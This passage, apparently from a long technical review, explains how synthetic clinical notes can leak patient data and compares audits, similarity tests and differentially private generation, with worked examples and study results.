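Now suppose the same 100 matches come from only 20 patients, with five each. Σ*dᵢ*² rises to 500 and the threshold to 77.4, so 70 is no longer enough. A single coin toss placed each patient, along with all five matches, so 70 matches amount to 14 heads in 20 tosses. A fair coin gives 14 or more heads about 6% of the time.

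Copied passages make this clustering extreme. One copied passage of 100 words contains 855 overlapping runs of 11 to 20 words, and the audit counts every one. The published result for the *New York Times* comments implies that the matches were about as concentrated as if three people had supplied them in equal numbers. If each person were equally likely to be in the training set or the held-out set, all three would be in the training set one time in eight by chance.

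The size of the surplus also sets a minimum for epsilon, the number that limits one person's influence under differential privacy. When the training and held-out halves are equal in size, the auditor subtracts the safety margin from the number of training matches, divides the result by the total number of matches to get a share *s*, and calculates ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). In the example with 100 different patients, *s* is 0.58, so epsilon must be at least about 0.3. For PII from the trained finance model, the minimum is 0.36.

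The paper's results for copied passages from two of the trained models need correcting. The lower bounds on the training half's share are higher than the observed shares, which is impossible for a lower bound calculated this way.

### Leaks of meaning in rewritten text

The reader comments did leak their meaning. An attacker who guessed "member" for the unusual records with the closest synthetic match reached an AUC of 0.93 on the comments, 0.86 on tweets and 0.75 on job adverts. In one example, a synthetic comment named the same Colombian football clubs as a real comment about the clubs and their drug-trafficking owners, and made the same argument in new words.

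The word-pair attack from *The Canary's Echo* scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on the rewritten text. Comparing that with the new audit's score isn't quite fair, because the older attack was used to detect planted canaries and the new audit to detect unusual real records. But the new audit takes much less work, since it needs no canaries or reference models.

With the trained models, the meaning-based attack did no better than chance on any of the three datasets. Searching for copied passages gave an AUC of 0.63 on the finance data and 0.53 on another set, while the word-pair attack did best on Panorama+, at 0.56. A hospital that rewrites notes one by one therefore has more reason to worry about preserved meaning than one that trains a model on all its notes to generate new ones.

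### Leaks the audit can miss

Only someone with the source records can run this audit, and they have to set the held-out records aside before generating anything. The two groups can differ in size. If 90% of patients go into training, chance alone should produce nine matches in the training group for every one in the held-out group, so 450 matches against 50 would be no evidence of a leak. But the split should be random, so a hospital that has already used all its notes can't simply take next year's as the control. New staff, drugs and phone numbers would make the two groups differ.

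The audit also finds only what the auditor chose to look for. The phrase "Went back in for the horses" has six words and no PII, so the first two counts would miss it. The third count might catch it if the rest of the synthetic note also resembled the vet's.

A bigger problem for the vet is that the test needs at least six matches from different people to detect a leak, even if every match falls in the training half. If the model leaked only her mobile number, there would be one match in the training half and none in the held-out half, and a single coincidental match would give the same result half the time. European regulators expect anonymisation to protect everyone in a dataset, so a hospital should read the individual matches even when the total passes the test.

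The audit should also count matching identifiers before anyone cleans the output. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, point out that when an audit finds no secrets in synthetic data, it is often because someone filtered the output. Deleting the vet's phone number from a synthetic note is sensible, but it also removes the best evidence that the model memorised her record. Numbers that match by coincidence should be deleted too, because people won't want their phone numbers in a note about alcohol dependence.

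### Tests based on similarity

Many teams measure how similar the synthetic text is to real text instead of using features. The simplest tests count shared words. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) compares each output with the training texts using ROUGE, a score based on shared word sequences, and treats a high maximum score as a warning of copying. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, only 13 of the 210,039 distinct ten-word strings in the synthetic notes also appeared in the real ones, and all 13 were standard phrases. This is good evidence that the model did not copy long passages, but it doesn't rule out paraphrasing.

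Overlap also picks up template text, as Ronaghi and colleagues found. Amin and colleagues avoid this by counting only features that one person has.

Embeddings can detect a paraphrase, but teams often infer too much from a low similarity score. *LusoClin* (2026), a set of synthetic notes in European Portuguese, cites the lack of excessive similarity to real notes as support for its privacy. Average similarity can be low even if a few notes are close to one patient's record.

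For tables, the most widely used test of this kind is the distance to the closest record. For each synthetic record, software finds the nearest training record and measures the distance. It does the same for real held-out records, and the data passes if the synthetic records are at least as far from the training data as the held-out ones. The comparison usually uses the 5th percentile of each set of distances, to focus on the closest matches.

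This test has a control group, but Amin and colleagues make better use of theirs. Suppose the synthetic notes have a distance of 0.40 to the source records and 0.50 to the held-out records, while the held-out records have a distance of 0.30 to the source records. The synthetic notes pass because they are farther from the source records than the held-out records are, even though they are closer to the records the model trained on than to similar records it never saw. A model with an odd style can pass just because its text is far from all real notes.

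The same doubt applies to *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, which found that its synthetic notes were further from the training notes than 204 real test notes were. Steier and colleagues describe a better variant of this comparison, which compares the synthetic data's distance to the training records with its distance to held-out records.

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) show in *The DCR Delusion* how much the usual test can miss. They generated more than 10,000 synthetic tables from census and bank data, and the great majority passed. Membership attacks on those tables still reached an AUC above 0.8 for some people. For one combination of generator and census data, every table passed, but attacks on all 1,000 training records reached an AUC above 0.8 for 54 people.

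Only one person in a US census sample of 48,842 had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. The value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables from generators trained on that person's record, and in none from generators trained without it. The distance test did not detect this leak because it gives every column the same weight, and the synthetic rows with that value differed from the person's record in most other columns. Similarly, the name of a very rare disease in a long synthetic discharge summary could reveal that a patient's record was in the training data.

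Publishing similarity scores can itself leak information about the training records. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) describes an attack that reconstructed 78% to 100% of the most unusual training records by repeatedly generating data and querying the scores. A hospital can report one result safely enough, but it shouldn't offer outsiders a tool that scores any text they submit.

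### The 2025 expert consensus

In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025), 13 privacy specialists rated proposed rules for testing synthetic data on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After three anonymous rounds, they agreed on ten of eleven statements.

They rejected similarity scores as stand-alone evidence of privacy, with a median rating of 4, because a synthetic record can resemble a real one that nobody could identify. A record that matches the known facts about someone may also contain sensitive details that are wrong.

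In place of similarity, Pilgram and colleagues recommend testing for membership and attribute disclosure. The recommendations most relevant to clinical notes are these:

- **Compare with non-members.** An attacker's success at guessing a diagnosis counts as a leak only to the extent that it exceeds their success for people outside the training data. The median rating was 5.
- **Check the absolute level too.** An AUC of 0.9 for members and 0.6 for non-members is worrying. An AUC of 0.4 against 0.1 has the same gap, but the attacker would do better by guessing at random.
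- **Test everyone.** Auditors should not test only patients they assume to be vulnerable, because the assumption may be wrong.
- **State what the attacker knows.** A test should name the facts it gives the attacker, since using every field doesn't always produce the worst case.

The panel could not agree on a passing threshold for membership attacks. The proposed one got a median rating of 3, so a hospital still has to decide how much leakage to accept.

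The panel was small, with thirteen technical experts and no patients or ethicists. Khaled El Emam, who helped design the study and voted in it, owns shares in a company that bought his synthetic-data business. Another panellist has led work on synthetic data that a UK regulator's data service licenses for a fee. These interests don't obviously explain the result, since the panel rejected the kind of test that companies selling synthetic data commonly use.

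The framework covers only tables with one row per person. Pilgram and colleagues expect their advice to hold for text too, but say that measuring the risk may require a different approach. The comparison with non-members is easy to apply to text, and Amin and colleagues' audit is one way to do it. Testing everyone is also possible, though Amin and colleagues' test of meaning covers only the most unusual 5% of records.

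An auditor will find it harder to state what the attacker knows, because a clinical note has no fixed columns from which to pick the facts a neighbour might know.

The framework also assumes that the training data contains no direct identifiers, so every risk the experts recommend measuring is one that remains after a hospital has removed the names and numbers.

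## Differentially private generation of clinical notes

With differential privacy, the hospital limits how much any one record can influence the generator, and does so before any text is written. The limit holds for everything the generator writes, including details nobody thought to look for. Every test so far instead searches finished text for something, such as a name, a copied passage or a suspicious match.

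### What epsilon limits

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same program, one on source records that include the vet's note and one on the same records without it. The program makes random choices, so each run could produce many different releases. The definition requires that

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*) + δ.

*M* is the program, *D* and *D′* are any two datasets that differ by one record, and *S* is any set of releases, such as those that mention a woman who went back into a fire for the horses. Epsilon (ε) sets the largest ratio allowed between the two probabilities. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) calls this plausible deniability, because the release would have looked much the same with or without any one text.

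Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. Researchers try to keep it below one divided by the number of records, because if delta equaled that value, even a program that published one whole record at random would qualify as differentially private.

The table shows what epsilon allows an attacker to learn about whether a record was in the training data, ignoring δ.

| Epsilon | Largest ratio | Belief can rise from 50% to | Belief can rise from 1% to |
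|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 1,024 | a number with 445 digits | practically 100% | practically 100% |

These limits apply even to an attacker who knows every other record. An epsilon of 1 is a strong guarantee by the standards of the field, but it still allows an attacker advantage of up to 0.46. The attack on the diagnosis-coding model, which had no differential privacy, achieved an advantage of 0.47.

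An epsilon of 8 guarantees almost no protection against membership inference, but it does limit the chance that the release reproduces unlikely details. Suppose that, if the model were trained without the vet's note, the chance of her story appearing anywhere in the release would be one in a billion. Training on her note could raise that chance to at most about three in a million, plus δ.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

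The usual way to train a language model under this guarantee is called DP-SGD. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random batch of notes. For each note, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change the model's parameters to predict that note better.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a set threshold, scale it down to the threshold.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise to the total, and use the result to adjust the model.
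4. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total, and stop training before the total exceeds the chosen epsilon.

For example, a model might have two parameters, a clipping threshold of 1 and a batch of two notes. The gradient of a routine note is (0.3, 0.4). Its length is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so it stays the same. The vet's note is so unusual that its gradient is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The two gradients then add up to (0.9, 1.2), and if the noise is (−0.7, 0.4), the update is (0.2, 1.6).

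The same update could have come from the routine note alone if the noise had been (−0.1, 1.2). With a noise standard deviation of 1, the update is about 1.5 times as likely with the vet's note as without it. Without clipping, the gradient from her note would have been far too large for the noise to hide.

The privacy loss from this one update is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.4. Adding up such losses over 1,000 steps would give an epsilon of 400, which is too large to be useful. Real accounting methods give much smaller totals, partly because the noise makes some of the losses negative, and partly because each note is in only some of the batches. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for example, a batch contained about 7% of the records on average.

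The hospital can then generate any number of notes from the trained model without raising epsilon. More notes may still give an attacker more evidence, as in *The Canary's Echo*, but the total stays within the limit set by epsilon.

These steps do not use a list of identifiers. Clipping limits the influence of the whole note, whether the unusual part is a surname, a rare disease or a habit of writing "both hands". The set *S* in the definition can be defined by any property of the text, including a slight shift in word pairs that no human reader would notice.

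### People and facts outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers whatever the hospital counts as one record. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* states that its guarantee applies to each note, not to each patient. A patient's epsilon is the epsilon per note multiplied by the number of notes. The family-practice notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used averaged 14 per patient, so an epsilon of 1 per note would become 14 for an average patient, and the largest ratio would rise from 2.7 to 1.2 million. A hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's notes as one record, but it then has to add more noise, which lowers quality, or train on more patients.

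Other people's records can also reveal information about a patient. If the hospital treated thirty people after the riding-school fire and each person's note mentions the vet who went back in, the model can learn the story without her note. Similarly, if most farm workers in the valley have a lung disease, the synthetic notes may show it, and a reader may guess that a particular farm worker has it. Differential privacy permits that guess because the reader could make it just as well without the worker's own record. Researchers usually want the notes because they show such patterns.

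Finally, the guarantee covers only data that passes through the private step. The original language model may have memorised a newspaper report of the fire. And if the hospital prompts the finished model with phrases from a real note, those phrases can appear in the output with no noise added to protect them. Even a list of medical terms can identify a patient. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* found that, in a large sample of hospital notes, more than 96% had a unique combination of terms in sections such as medication.

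### A large effect from a very weak guarantee

Xin and colleagues ran their linkage attack on exam cases rewritten by privately trained versions of GPT-2. The attack uses three known facts to find a record and scores how much of the original it reveals. To measure usefulness, they had another language model answer each exam question from the rewritten case. GPT-4o rated the text's coherence from 1 to 5.

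| Patient description | Semantic distance (higher is more private) | Exam accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.69 | 3.79 |
| Synthetic, no differential privacy | 0.52 | 0.61 | 3.48 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 1,024 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 2.23 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 64 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 2.14 |
| Synthetic, epsilon 3 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
| None | – | 0.44 | – |

Even at epsilon 1,024, the attack found almost nothing. But the text was useless for the task, because the model that answered the questions did slightly better without a patient description than with it. One sample at epsilon 3 describes a man in good general health with no abnormalities on examination, then lists tenderness throughout his back and limbs and a mass in his abdomen.

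The formal guarantee cannot explain this, since a ratio with 445 digits rules out nothing in practice. Something else in the training must have reduced the leakage. Epsilon is an upper limit on leakage, calculated for the worst possible attacker, and the actual leakage can be far below it.

Clipping is the most likely cause. Xin and colleagues used neither clipping nor noise in the version without differential privacy, so moving to epsilon 1,024 added both clipping and a little noise. The noise grew much larger between epsilon 1,024 and epsilon 3, but the scores hardly changed. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests why clipping might matter so much. The model predicts rare words such as names and numbers poorly, so they produce large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most. As a result, the model learns the style of the text better than its facts. A run with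 clipping but no noise would directly test whether clipping is the cause.

The model may also have learned poorly, which would leave it little to leak. The privately trained GPT-2 could not invent a suitable patient from the exam answer in each prompt, as a competent writer could have. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect one implementation, and that better methods may lose less.

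The study lacked a control group, and comparing the private model with the ordinary one cannot separate memorisation from good guessing. The private model received the same prompts and revealed far less, which could mean that most of what the ordinary model revealed was memorised. But the private model produced such poor text that it may also have lost the textbook knowledge that makes harmless guesses possible.

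### Identifiers in privately generated notes

Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, instead tested whether a synthetic note contained any identifier from the real note used to prompt it. They trained three models on the i2b2-2014 collection, 1,304 clinical notes in which annotators had marked the identifiers and replaced them with realistic substitutes. To generate each synthetic note, they gave a model key phrases from one real note, with the marked identifiers removed.

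The table shows how many of the 1,304 real notes had an identifier reappear, averaged over three runs with the shorter of two prompts.

| Epsilon | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 30 | 19 | 28 |
| No differential privacy | 29 | 25 | 49 |

At epsilon 1, between 1% and 2% of the notes contained identifiers, usually only one. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that private training does not by itself make notes compliant with HIPAA. Differential privacy does not forbid particular words, so a scan for identifiers is still necessary.

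The counts are weaker evidence that the models leaked their training data. In one of the two printed examples, a patient "continues to work at Alaska Air". The prompt kept "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote "Alaska Airlines", which any model that knows the airline might have written. In the other, the patient is Brian Martin and his doctor is Dr. Easterling. The prompt still contained "Dear Dr. Easterling", and the synthetic letter is signed by a "Martin Easterling". "Martin" may have come from the patient's record, but it is also a common first name.

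For Llama 3.1, the count was almost the same with epsilon 1 as with no privacy, which suggests that most of its matches had little to do with memorisation. Testing against held-out notes, or testing the same models before training, would have shown how many matches to expect by chance. For GPT-2 Large, private training cut the count from 49 to 15, and from 38 to 11 with the longer prompt. Some of that drop is probably memorisation that private training prevented. When the team left identifiers in the prompts, the two Llama models reproduced them for about 260 to 320 notes whatever the epsilon, so leaving identifiers in the prompts did far more harm than using a weak privacy guarantee.

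The loss of quality also depended on the model. GPT-2 Large used 24% of the requested phrases without differential privacy but 5% to 6% with it, and its notes' similarity in meaning to the real notes fell from 0.60 to about 0.42. Llama 3.1 used about a fifth of the phrases either way, and its notes' similarity fell only from 0.62 to between 0.58 and 0.61. These scores do not measure whether the notes would be useful to a clinician or for training software, and the team did not test either use.

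The study again measures privacy by counting identifiers, so it leaves out the rest of the patient's story. The prompt for the airline employee also mentioned his age, his implanted defibrillator, the moment he felt it fire and his stressful family obligations. The synthetic note repeats nearly all of this. These phrases come straight from his record through the prompt, where the private training does not protect them, so the epsilon of 1 applies to the model but not to the notes it wrote from these prompts. A colleague at the airline could recognise him even if the count of identifiers were zero.

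### Planted drug names under different defences

Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem of chance matches by planting invented drug names, such as "Mabsartinib", that no model could guess. An identifier scan would flag none of them, because drug names are not on the HIPAA list and clinical notes contain many that should stay.

They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on records protected in different ways. They then gave it each planted record up to the drug name and calculated the chance that it would write that name next. They also ranked each name against 6,300 similar invented names they had not planted.

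| Defence | Chance of writing the planted name, from 1 copy to 64 | Names ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% to 99% | 86% |
| Removing identifiers | 7% to 94% | 87% |
| Goldfish | levels off at 30–40% | 53% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | one in a billion to one in a thousand | 12% |
| Rewriting by GPT-5.5, replacing rare details | negligible for most names | 5% |
| Differential privacy, epsilon 8 | below one in 100 billion | 0% |

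Goldfish is a training method that skips about a quarter of the words when the model learns from a record. With differential privacy, the model was no more likely to write the names than a model that had never seen the records. A larger model, gpt-oss-20b, had the same methods at the two extremes. It ranked 68% of the names first after training on records with identifiers removed, and none after differentially private training.

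The protection again exceeded the guarantee, which covers one copy of a record. For a name planted 64 times, the formal epsilon is 64 × 8 = 512, which is too large to guarantee meaningful privacy, yet the model still did not learn the name. Similarly, three of the five canaries in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* leaked after ordinary training, but none leaked at epsilon 8, even with 100 copies of each.

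Differential privacy also reduced what the model learned about medicine. Zhao and colleagues found that the model trained with it was worse than most of the other trained versions at predicting unseen records and medications. They favour rewriting with instructions to replace rare details, which kept nearly all the benefit of ordinary training. But that method has no privacy guarantee, and its average result hides exceptions. Among the names planted 16 times, the model had a 0.5% chance of writing the most exposed name and practically no chance of writing the next most exposed.

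Membership inference attacks also weaken under private training. Without it, Sun and colleagues' best measure reached an AUC of 0.77 for discharge summaries of patients with many conditions. At epsilon 4, it reached 0.57 against a privately trained generator, which could be due to chance with so few patients. It reached 0.66 against EPSVec, another private method, at the same epsilon. The privacy guarantee at epsilon 4 would allow much stronger attacks than either of these.

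### Text quality at strict settings

Private training has often produced poor text. In *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025), Çano and Habernal trained five models on three collections of text, including verbal autopsies, which are accounts of a death used to establish its cause. Stronger privacy made the output at least 77% shorter and at least 9% less grammatical. Software that used this text to recognise causes of death and other categories also became less accurate.

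Newer methods do much better. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* presents a method that writes full-length hospital notes one section at a time, each from a list of medical terms, and can also add noise to the terms. It then generates several versions of each note and keeps the most fluent, without weakening the privacy guarantee. With an epsilon of 2 for both terms and notes, its output scored 0.31 on MAUVE, which measures how closely two collections of text resemble each other overall and has a maximum of 1. Two earlier private methods scored 0.01, and the new method without privacy scored 0.59.

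Three physicians compared 412 pairs of notes. The new method won 52% to 54% of its comparisons at epsilon 8, while one of the earlier methods won 12%. Two physicians checked notes written at epsilon 5 for clinical errors, and one of them found none in 9 of a sample of 20. Errors in the other notes they reviewed included contradictory medications and a stomach drug described as an antibiotic.

Software trained on the synthetic notes to assign broad groups of diagnoses scored an F1 of 0.52 at epsilon 2, compared with 0.50 for synthetic notes generated without differential privacy and 0.57 for real notes. A test based on 204 notes is probably too noisy to show how much differential privacy lowers the score.

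Other methods avoid private training. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) applies the privacy limit while an existing model picks each word, and can generate long texts with less than four to eight times the computation of ordinary generation. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports better results than private training at epsilon 1 with the same underlying model. On medical abstracts, its accuracy was 32.7% at epsilon 1 and 32.5% at epsilon 4. However, published abstracts are easier material than hospital notes, and accuracy that barely changes with epsilon may depend largely on the model's earlier training. *How to DP-fy Your Data* still rates private training as the best method for quality when a team has enough data and computing power.

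Liu and colleagues tested whether private synthetic text passes on new facts. They invented a world of creatures and described it in about 200,000 documents, with each tested fact appearing in about 200 of them. They then trained a model on synthetic versions of the documents and asked it about those facts.

| Synthetic text | Correct answers | Resemblance to the originals (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|
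| No differential privacy | 92.5% | 0.83 |
| Epsilon 100 | 13.7% | – |
| Epsilon 10 | 3.9% | 0.73 |

A model with no training on the documents got 1.1% right. At epsilon 10 the text still looked much like the originals but contained almost none of their facts, even though differential privacy allows a model to learn something that 200 records have in common. The team used large batches and over five times the usual computing power, so poor settings probably don't explain the loss. For news, private text began to help only with facts that appeared in roughly 600 or more articles.

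How much usefulness a hospital loses with private notes therefore depends on what it needs them for. Notes generated with an epsilon between 2 and 8 can already imitate the structure and vocabulary of real ones, and may be good enough for testing software or training it to recognise common diagnoses. They are poorly suited to studying a new side effect or a disease that occurs in only fifty of ten thousand notes, because current methods would probably lose much of what those fifty notes have in common along with the details that identify each patient.
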